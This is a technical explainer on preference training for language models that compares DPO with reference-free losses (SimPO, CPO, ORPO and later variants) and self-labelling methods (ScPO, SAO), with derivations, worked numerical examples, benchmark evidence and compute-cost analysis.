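# Preference training without a reference model or outside labels: SimPO, self-consistency preference optimisation and DPO compared

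## How direct preference optimisation works and what it depends on

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It still needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, and someone or something to label the better answer in each pair.

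Researchers have since tried to remove each of these requirements. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. Self-consistency preference optimisation (ScPO) takes the labels from the model's own answers. A method can make either change or both.

DPO is still widely used. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition November 2026), Lambert (2025) says that DPO and related methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. He still recommends that most practitioners start with them, because they are easy to implement and perform well.

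### Log-probabilities, imitation and preference pairs

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.27.

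For an answer of several hundred tokens, the product becomes extremely small, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Here the natural logarithms are −0.51, −0.69 and −0.11, and their sum, −1.31, is the answer's log-probability. A log-probability is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more probable answers. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. DPO uses this sum, while SimPO divides it by the number of tokens to get an average, here −0.44, which is easier to compare across lengths.

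After its first training on bulk text, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which for SFT is minus the log-probability of the example answer.

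A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The rejected answer provides a bad example, which imitation lacks. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and the comparison carries extra information. In a summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the chosen summaries alone and saw no significant improvement over the SFT model they started from. DPO, trained on the full pairs, won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF with its usual algorithm, PPO, won 57%.

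### From a reward with a penalty to a loss on pairs

The derivation of DPO begins with the goal of RLHF. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the reward, a score for how good the answer is. The policy, π, is the language model in training, and ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model. The goal is to

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x), and it is zero when the two models are identical. The factor β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and because the policy could otherwise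 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the goal by −β turns it into a minimisation, of the average of log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β. Those terms combine into a single KL divergence between the policy and a new distribution, opt, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect:

opt(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so opt is the best possible policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled by the constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

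Suppose a prompt had only two possible answers, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy would give the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, however high the reward.

The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the formula round and solve it for the reward:

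r(x, y) = β · log( opt(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there and still unknown, but it depends on the prompt alone. The next ingredient removes it. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the probability that people prefer one answer a function of the difference between the two rewards. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one,

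P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains contains only log-probabilities, which a computer gets by running each model once over each answer. Putting the policy in the place of opt, and taking minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed label, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

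loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The quantity inside σ is the DPO margin. Each of its two terms acts as an implicit reward, equal to β times the amount by which an answer's log-probability under the policy exceeds its log-probability under the reference model. Confining rewards to this form does not limit the preferences or best policies they can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that each family of such functions has exactly one member of the DPO form.

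The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about people, and it fits real data awkwardly because it describes preferences as probabilities, while most datasets hold a single verdict per pair. With a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so no margin is large enough to minimise it. Lambert lists two variants, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and conservative DPO, that address the resulting overfitting by allowing for noise in the labels.

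### One pair, worked through

Consider a pair some way into training, with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one.

| Answer | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Gain over reference | Policy average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 100 | −80 | −90 | +10 | −0.80 |
| Rejected | 50 | −35 | −40 | +5 | −0.70 |

With β = 0.1, the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and 0.5. The DPO margin is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so every gain is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen from 0.693 to 0.474.

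The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of β · σ(−margin). For this pair the strength is 0.038, down from 0.05 at the start. A pair that the policy still ranked wrongly, with a margin of −2, would get 0.088. Training thus gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

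The loss depends only on the gap between the two gains. If the policy's log-probabilities were −95 and −50, the gains would be −5 and −10. The margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.474, but both answers would be less probable than before training. Lambert describes this fall in both probabilities as one of DPO's core issues, with practical effects that nobody has yet established.

The last column of the table shows that the policy still gives the chosen answer a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one, −0.80 against −0.70. DPO's measure still puts the pair in the right order, because the chosen answer has gained more since the start of training. The numbers in the table are invented, but Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked the training pairs of a DPO model and found that the average log-probability ranked the chosen answer higher in only about half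 of them.

The SimPO paper treats this as a flaw because the average log-probability is close to what guides the model when it generates text, which it does without a reference model. The point is fair but not decisive. DPO's derivation concerns change relative to the reference model, and a good answer may well contain less predictable words than a bad one. Only experiments can settle whether training on the average produces a better model.

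### A reference model and a source of labels

A simple implementation of DPO runs the policy and the reference model side by side, which, according to Lambert, doubles memory use. Because the reference model never changes, one can compute and store its log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training, which halves peak memory. This requires one extra pass over the data, so dropping the reference model still saves resources, but less than going from two models to one would suggest.

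The reference model's other function, keeping the policy close to its starting point, is harder to replace. The DPO loss has no separate KL term; as Liu and colleagues note, the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model's log-probabilities. Without them, no part of the loss would tie the policy to its starting point. Most variants keep them. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight losses, of which five keep the ratio to a reference model and three (SimPO, ORPO and ASFT) do not.

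The loss works with labels from any source that can mark one answer as better than another. Rafailov and colleagues used human judgements for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier for film reviews. Lambert reports that most popular preference datasets now use a frontier model, rather than people, to rate the outputs of other models. This is cheaper, but the labels still come from outside the model being trained, and they reflect the rater's biases, such as favouring long answers and answers that resemble its own.

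A method can keep or replace each of DPO's two dependencies, the reference model and outside labels, which gives four combinations. DPO and iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO) keep both. IRPO pairs correct with incorrect solutions by checking them against known answers. SimPO needs no reference model because it scores an answer by its average log-probability under the policy alone, but it needs as many outside labels as DPO. Meng and colleagues took their labels from an existing dataset and from separate reward models.

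ScPO changes only the labels on this list. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the policy solves each problem several times, and a solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one. The ScPO loss contains the same ratios as DPO's and still needs a reference model, which is the model from the start of each training round, so switching from DPO to ScPO saves no memory.

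*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), which uses neither a reference model nor outside labels. The model makes up user queries while playing assigned personas, writes two answers to each, picks the better one, and is then trained on these choices with SimPO. The data is not quite fully self-synthetic, because the personas come from an existing public collection. The starting models were also instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so their ability to judge answers came partly from their developers' earlier data.

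| | Labels from outside the model | Labels from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model kept** | DPO | ScPO |
| **No reference model** | SimPO | SAO |

### Where the answers come from

The answers in preference data can come from a different source than the labels. In a fixed dataset, the answers were written before the training run, usually by other models. A typical example is the dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic that Rafailov and colleagues used. It contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers from an unidentified large model and a label showing which one a human preferred. The alternative is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy.

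Methods differ in how often they sample answers from the model being trained. For one set of experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, once, before training began. They used a separate reward model to pick the best and the worst, so the pairs combined the model's own answers with outside labels. ScPO samples new answers from the latest version of the policy in every round, and online forms of DPO do so throughout training.

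Lambert gives, as one of two main explanations for why DPO performs worse than reinforcement learning, that DPO trains on answers written by earlier or different models. How much this matters is unsettled. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model released in November 2024, found that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. A year later, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than which model wrote the text. Any comparison between two losses therefore has to use the same source of answers for both, or it may measure the effect of the data instead.

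### What the benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2, one of four benchmarks that recur in this literature, measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 instructions. The judge strongly favours longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. The paper corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then setting the length difference to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% for the same model.

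Arena-Hard measures a model's win rate against a fixed baseline model on 500 difficult prompts, again with a language model as judge. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* how they built it from queries that users had typed into the comparison site Chatbot Arena.

The problems in the other two benchmarks have known correct answers, so both measure accuracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the known one exactly. The Llama 3 8B base model that Prasad and colleagues started with solved 41% of the GSM8K test problems and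 14% of those in MATH.

The evidence for SimPO comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use another model to judge which response is better, while the evidence for ScPO comes mainly from GSM8K, MATH and a set of logic puzzles, which score answers for correctness. A five-point gain therefore measures something different for each method.

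## Losses that need no reference model: SimPO, ORPO and CPO

DPO scores an answer by how far its log-probability has risen since training began, so it needs a reference model as the baseline. SimPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) score answers with the policy alone. ORPO and CPO, unlike SimPO, include an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

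### The SimPO loss in three steps

Step one removes the reference model from the DPO loss and keeps the policy's own log-probability as the score:

score = β · log π(y | x)

This score depends heavily on length. In the worked pair from the last section, the policy gives the 100-token chosen answer a log-probability of −80 and the 50-token rejected answer −35. Even if both answers averaged −0.70 per token, the chosen one would score 35 lower. Training would have to make up that difference by inflating the probability of long answers, and Meng and colleagues warn that this can make the model's output degenerate. In DPO, long answers also have low log-probabilities under the reference model, so subtracting these cancels much of the effect of length.

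Step two divides by the number of tokens, |y|:

score = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

The two answers now have averages of −0.80 and −0.70. Raising e to the power of each average gives the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities, which is 0.45 for the chosen answer and 0.50 for the rejected one. Several of the losses below use this per-token probability, written p(y).

Step three subtracts a target margin, γ, from the difference between the two scores. The idea comes from classifiers, where a wider margin between two classes often helps a model generalise. The full loss for one pair is

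loss = −log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β / |y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the scores of the worked pair are −1.6 and −1.4. Subtracting γ from their difference of −0.2 gives a margin of −1.2 and a loss of 1.463. DPO's loss on the same pair was 0.474.

The target margin γ shifts the loss curve. A pair whose chosen answer leads by exactly γ has a loss of 0.693, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. With these settings, a lead of γ means that the chosen answer's average log-probability is 0.5 higher, which makes its per-token probability 1.65 times the rejected answer's.

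The two losses also give different measures of how much the policy has learned. Under the reference model, the averages were −0.90 and −0.80, so both answers have gained 0.10 per token since training began. SimPO's margin is still −1.2, as it was at the start. DPO's loss fell from 0.693 to 0.474 only because the chosen answer has twice as many tokens as the rejected one, and so twice the total gain.

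Meng and colleagues also rearrange the DPO loss to show what γ replaces. DPO's margin is the policy's difference in log-probability minus the reference model's, each multiplied by β. For the worked pair, this is −4.5 − (−5.0) = 0.5. The reference model therefore sets a separate target margin for each pair, whereas SimPO uses the constant γ for every pair.

Most of these ingredients date from the spring of 2023. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scored answers by their average log-probability. Its ranking loss is the amount by which the worse answer's average exceeds the better one's, and is zero when the order is right. Yuan and colleagues left out a margin because results were good without one and tuning it took time. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared summed log-probabilities instead and did use a margin. Both methods add an SFT term. SimPO combined the average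 and the margin in DPO's smooth log σ loss and dropped the SFT term.

### Does generation follow the average log-probability?

Meng and colleagues justify SimPO's score by arguing that it matches generation, which they say roughly follows the average log-probability. As evidence, they cite the mismatch mentioned in the last section, where the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO ranked correctly in UltraFeedback, the public preference dataset they trained on. SimPO avoids this mismatch only because its score is defined as the average log-probability.

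Generation mostly does not follow the average log-probability per token, and the finding matters only if it does. A model sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with the probability it has computed, so its chance of producing a whole answer depends on the summed log-probability. The policy in the worked example is more than 10^19 times as likely to produce the exact rejected answer as the exact chosen one, and dividing by length does not change that. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens at each step, also without dividing by length. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never compares whole answers.

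The average does matter when a program ranks finished texts of different lengths. Meng and colleagues note that beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel, often ranks them by the average, as do some multiple-choice tests. In their main evaluations, they sampled at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 for AlpacaEval 2 and decoded greedily for Arena-Hard, so they used neither method. A score that matched sampling at temperature 1 would be the plain sum from step one, but when they removed the division by length from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text.

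The SimPO paper also reports an experiment that helps separate the effect of the mismatch from that of length. The experiment added length normalisation to DPO but kept the reference model, so the mismatch between the score and the average log-probability remained. For a model trained from the Mistral 7B base model, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, it lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached 32.1%. The paper's explanation is that chosen and rejected answers differed systematically in length only in the first dataset. Length normalisation accounts for nearly the whole gap between DPO and SimPO in the first case, but something else, possibly the mismatch, accounts for it in the second.

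SimPO's score also agreed with the preference labels on held-out pairs more often than DPO's score did. However, this accuracy is an imperfect guide to quality, because raising γ continued to increase it after the model's answers had begun to get worse.

There is also an argument for keeping the reference model in the score. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, use Bayes' rule to split an answer's log-probability into parts:

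log π(y | x) = log π(x | y) + log π(y) − log π(x)

The first part measures how closely the answer fits this prompt. The second measures how common the answer is regardless of the prompt, and it is high for stock phrases such as "That's a great question". The third is the same for both answers. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of the second part, as long as the two models are still similar. SimPO divides by length instead, which doesn't remove it, so a pair can get a large loss just because the better answer's wording is less common.

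The mismatch is thus a reasonable motivation for SimPO but a weak explanation of its results.

### How strongly each loss pushes on each token

SimPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's, with a strength of β · σ(−margin), except that SimPO divides the strength for each answer by that answer's length.

For the worked pair, DPO applies a strength of 0.038 to every token in both answers. SimPO divides its strength of 2 × σ(1.2), or about 1.54, by each answer's length, so each of the 100 tokens in the chosen answer gets about 0.015 and each of the 50 tokens in the rejected answer gets about 0.031.

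DPO thus gives every token the same push, so the longer answer receives the larger total, 3.8 against 1.9. SimPO instead divides an equal total push among each answer's tokens, so each token of the shorter answer receives more. Meng and colleagues connect DPO's pattern with its tendency to exploit length, since long answers can dominate the updates. The absolute sizes, 0.038 and 0.015, mean little by themselves, because the learning rate multiplies them and the best learning rate differs between methods.

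The losses also weight pairs differently. DPO ranks this pair correctly and updates the model at 38% of its maximum strength, while SimPO ranks it incorrectly and updates at 77% of its own maximum.

Tokens with equal weight do not change the model equally. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how much each token would change the parameters of Llama 3 8B. Most tokens would change them very little, while a small minority would change them a great deal, and these were mostly tokens to which the model had given a low probability. In one example, a rejected answer sorts five numbers incorrectly because its final number is wrong, and that number is a low-probability token. Their method, ConfPO, applies the SimPO loss only to tokens whose probability is below the average for their answer. They report better results than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard without extra computation.

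### CPO: an anchor to the chosen answers

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation. Its loss has two terms:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺ | x) − β · log π(y⁻ | x) ) − log π(y⁺ | x)

The first term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. To justify this choice, Xu and colleagues prove that the term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, if the reference model is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of chosen answers. Their theorem does not cover the usual reference model, the SFT model from the start of training.

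The first term uses the plain sum, so it has the length problem from step one. With β = 0.1, the example pair has a margin of −4.5 and a preference loss of 4.51, mainly because the chosen answer is longer. The problem probably matters less in translation, where two versions of a sentence tend to be about the same length.

Xu and colleagues derive the second term, the SFT term, from a constraint that keeps the policy close, in KL divergence, to the distribution of the chosen answers. This term replaces the reference model as an anchor, but it ties the policy to those answers instead of to the starting model.

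The CPO experiments began with ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and about 22,000 preference pairs. Most pairs came from three translations of the same sentence, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by the ALMA model itself. Two automatic quality models scored the translations, and the best and worst became the pair. For translation out of English, CPO raised the average score given by one of these quality models from 82.7 to 85.7. Plain DPO lowered it slightly to 82.1, and SFT on the chosen translations lowered it to 82.4.

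The models that scored translation quality had also selected the training data, which could have inflated the result. Xu and colleagues therefore asked four bilingual speakers to rate 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6, which suggests a real improvement.

Removing either term from CPO's loss made the results worse, and adding the SFT term to DPO improved its results significantly. CPO both adds an SFT term and drops the reference model, so much of its advantage over plain DPO may come from the SFT term.

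### ORPO: supervised fine-tuning with a penalty

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training into one stage. They started from the finding that fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue dataset also raised the log-probability of the rejected answers. The model was learning what dialogue looks like in general, and the SFT loss has no term that penalises the worse style.

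ORPO adds a mild penalty for this. It uses the odds of an answer, odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)), where p(y) is the per-token probability:

loss = −log p(y⁺) − λ · log σ( log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻) )

In the worked pair, the chosen answer has odds of 0.82 and the rejected answer has odds of 0.99. The difference between their logarithms is −0.19, which gives a penalty of 0.79 before weighting. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B. At that weight, the penalty adds 0.08 to the loss and the SFT term adds 0.80.

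Most of the training therefore comes from the SFT term. In CPO this term stabilises a model that can already translate, while in ORPO it replaces the separate SFT stage.

Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities to keep the penalty mild. For per-token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the log-probabilities differ by 0.12, but the log-odds differ by 0.81. A small lead in probability is therefore enough to keep the odds-based penalty low, and training does not have to lower the rejected answer's probability much. They consider this important for a model that has not yet adapted to the task, because strongly suppressing the rejected answer could also suppress tokens needed in good answers.

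The evidence that ORPO can do without a separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage depends on model size. When a trained reward model judged comparisons on the Anthropic dialogues, ORPO won 42% against DPO at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. Meng and colleagues later found that ORPO worked better when it started from an SFT model than from a base model, which weakens the case for dropping the separate stage.

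The table below compares the four losses on the worked pair. The last two columns show how strongly each loss raises the probability of a chosen token and lowers that of a rejected one.

| Loss | Score of an answer | Target margin | SFT term | Push up per chosen token | Push down per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | Log-probability minus the reference model's | None | No | 0.038 | 0.038 |
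| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | Average log-probability | γ | No | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| CPO (β = 0.1) | Summed log-probability | None | Yes | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| ORPO (λ = 0.1) | Log-odds of the per-token probability | None | Yes | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The values are best compared within each row. Here SimPO pushes each rejected token down twice as hard as it pushes each chosen token up. ORPO pushes the chosen tokens up about five times as hard as it pushes the rejected ones down, and CPO about eleven times. ORPO and CPO are much closer to imitation because they include an SFT term. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO, its accuracy on GSM8K improved but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell.

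### Later changes to the SimPO loss

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, changed the shape of the score. SimPO's score is β times the logarithm of the per-token probability. AlphaPO uses a family of curves with a parameter α:

score = β · (1 − p(y)^(−α)) / α

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. With a positive α, the curve is steeper at low probabilities, so a change in the probability of an unlikely answer affects the score more.

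Gupta and colleagues illustrate the effect with two one-token answers whose log-probabilities are −1 and −2. If the chosen answer is the more probable one, the gradient's size is 1.26 at α = 0, 0.44 at α = 1 and almost zero at α = 2. If the order is wrong, the gradient's size is 3.41, 46.8 and 383 at the same values of α. A large α therefore concentrates training almost entirely on wrongly ordered pairs. The gradient for the correctly ordered pair doesn't fall steadily as α increases, however, since it is 1.63 at α = 0.25, larger than at α = 0.

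A slightly positive α worked best in their experiments. It improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7% to 10%, relative to SimPO, for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Results for Gemma 2 9B were mixed. α is a fourth value to tune, alongside β, γ and the learning rate.

SimPER takes the opposite approach and removes β and γ altogether. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, simply subtract one per-token probability from the other:

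loss = p(y⁻) − p(y⁺)

The name refers to perplexity, 1 / p(y), a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For the worked pair, the loss is 0.50 − 0.45, or about 0.05. The user still has to choose a learning rate.

SimPER pushes on each answer in proportion to that answer's own per-token probability, so the push on a rejected answer fades as the answer becomes improbable. In DPO and SimPO, it fades only when the margin grows. In Xiao and colleagues' training runs with Mistral 7B, the chosen answers lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO. But they overstate the problem with DPO when they say that its push on the rejected answer becomes infinitely large relative to its push on the chosen one as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. Their ratio divides by that probability, but the probability's gradient shrinks as well.

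SimPER's loss uses the AlphaPO score with α = −1, without the log σ around it, whereas Gupta and colleagues got their best AlphaPO results with α slightly above zero. Since the two losses also differ in β and γ, these results do not establish which value of α is better.

A third group of methods adjusts the margin for each pair, as the reference model implicitly does in DPO. Liao and colleagues' method, RMiPO, calculates the margin from the policy alone. It first measures how much the prompt raises each answer's log-probability, log π(y | x) − log π(y), a quantity known as pointwise mutual information. This removes the part of the log-probability that reflects how common the answer is in general. With Δ for the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's, the margin is

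γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, Δ))

If the rejected answer fits the prompt at least as well as the chosen one, Δ is zero or negative and the pair gets the largest margin. At Δ = 1 the margin is 37% of the way from γ_min to γ_max, and at Δ = 3 it is 5% of the way. RMiPO therefore keeps training on pairs that the policy does not yet separate and trains less on pairs that it separates clearly. It needs each answer's log-probability without the prompt, but Liao and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

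### What dropping the reference model saves

Papers on reference-free losses claim large savings over DPO. Xu and colleagues say that DPO needs twice the memory and processing time of ordinary fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per batch for DPO, because two models each process two answers, and two for ORPO.

The measured saving is much smaller. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO.

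Removing the reference model saves at most about a quarter of the training time. The reference model only runs forward, while the policy also needs a backward pass to compute its gradients, which takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. The policy's share of the work is therefore about three times the reference model's. The reference model also takes up less memory than the policy. It adds one set of weights, while the policy needs space for its own weights, the gradients, the optimiser state and the intermediate results of the forward pass.

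Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance, as described in the last section, removes most of the remaining advantage of losses that need no reference model. TRL, an open-source training library, has a setting that does this and then discards the reference model, according to its documentation page *dpo trainer*. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can then match SimPO's memory use, but note that computing the log-probabilities in advance was not standard practice in 2024.

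The time saving is more persistent because the reference model still has to process every answer once. A single run with one pass over the data therefore takes about as long as before. But if a developer trains ten times on the same pairs to compare settings, and reuses the reference model's results each time, the one reference pass makes up only about 3% of the total work.

Such comparisons are normal, and SimPO has more settings to compare. Trying every combination of the values that Meng and colleagues list would take 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO, and a 20% saving per run would fall far short of offsetting the extra runs.

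Two common training setups change how much memory and compute the reference model requires. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Switching off the additional weights turns the policy back into the reference model, so DPO needs extra forward passes but no second copy of the model, even if the reference outputs aren't computed in advance. When training runs in rounds, as in ScPO, the developer has to repeat the reference pass for every round.

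## Keeping training stable without a reference model

Dropping the reference model saves some time and memory, but it also removes the only part of the DPO loss that ties the policy to its starting point. SimPO doesn't directly replace that part, so its stability depends on the training data, a low learning rate, a moderate target margin γ and checks during the run.

### What the reference model contributes to the loss

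As the last section explained, the reference model gives DPO a separate target margin for each pair, where SimPO has one fixed γ. The margin for a pair is

γ_ref = β · log( ref(y⁺ | x) / ref(y⁻ | x) )

The reference model affects the loss only through this number, which each pair has before training begins and keeps throughout.

The difference between a separate margin for each pair and a fixed one matters from the first update. At that point the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a DPO margin of zero and gets half the maximum gradient weight. SimPO's weight depends on how the starting model ranks the pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, suppose the chosen answer's average log-probability is 1.0 above the rejected one's in one pair, equal to it in a second and 1.0 below it in a third. After subtracting γ, the SimPO margins are 1, −1 and −3, so the pairs get 27%, 73% and 95% of the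 maximum weight. SimPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the starting model ranks in the opposite order to the label. Some of these are useful hard cases, but others have a wrong label or a good chosen answer in unusual words.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, suggest that a reference model sets smaller margins for easy examples and larger ones for hard examples. But if an easy example is one the reference model already ranks correctly, the formula does the opposite. γ_ref is positive for such a pair, so the policy has to favour the preferred response by more than it already does.

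They also plotted the reference model's log-probability gap during DPO training of a small model, Pythia 1B. The gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, which they take to suggest that a reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin when the data is fixed. However, the plot shows averages over whole batches, which hide the spread between individual pairs, so it cannot show that one constant would suit every pair.

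Better evidence comes from adding a fixed margin, γ, to DPO. If the reference model already supplies a margin, a second one should not help. Meng and colleagues found that adding γ left the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 almost unchanged for the Mistral 7B base model (15.1% to 15.2%) and lowered it for the instruction-tuned version (26.8% to 23.0%). In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) found that scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell steadily as they raised the fixed margin in DPO.

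The choice of reference model may matter little. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters with length-normalised DPO, using seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in turn. They concluded that the choice mattered little. In their view, the preference pairs supply most of the training signal, and the reference model only checks grammatical coherence. They measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly but did not evaluate generated text, so the claim about coherence remains a conjecture.

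### SimPO's core as a reward with an entropy bonus

DPO's derivation starts from a reward with a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün derive the core of SimPO in the same way, but they replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy. The entropy of the policy, H(π), is the average of −log π(y | x) over its own answers, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The goal becomes

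maximise: average r(x, y) + α · H(π)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy now contains no reference model:

opt(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = α · log opt(y | x) + α · log Z(x). In the Bradley–Terry model, Z(x) cancels as it did for DPO, which leaves

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( α · log π(y⁺ | x) − α · log π(y⁻ | x) )

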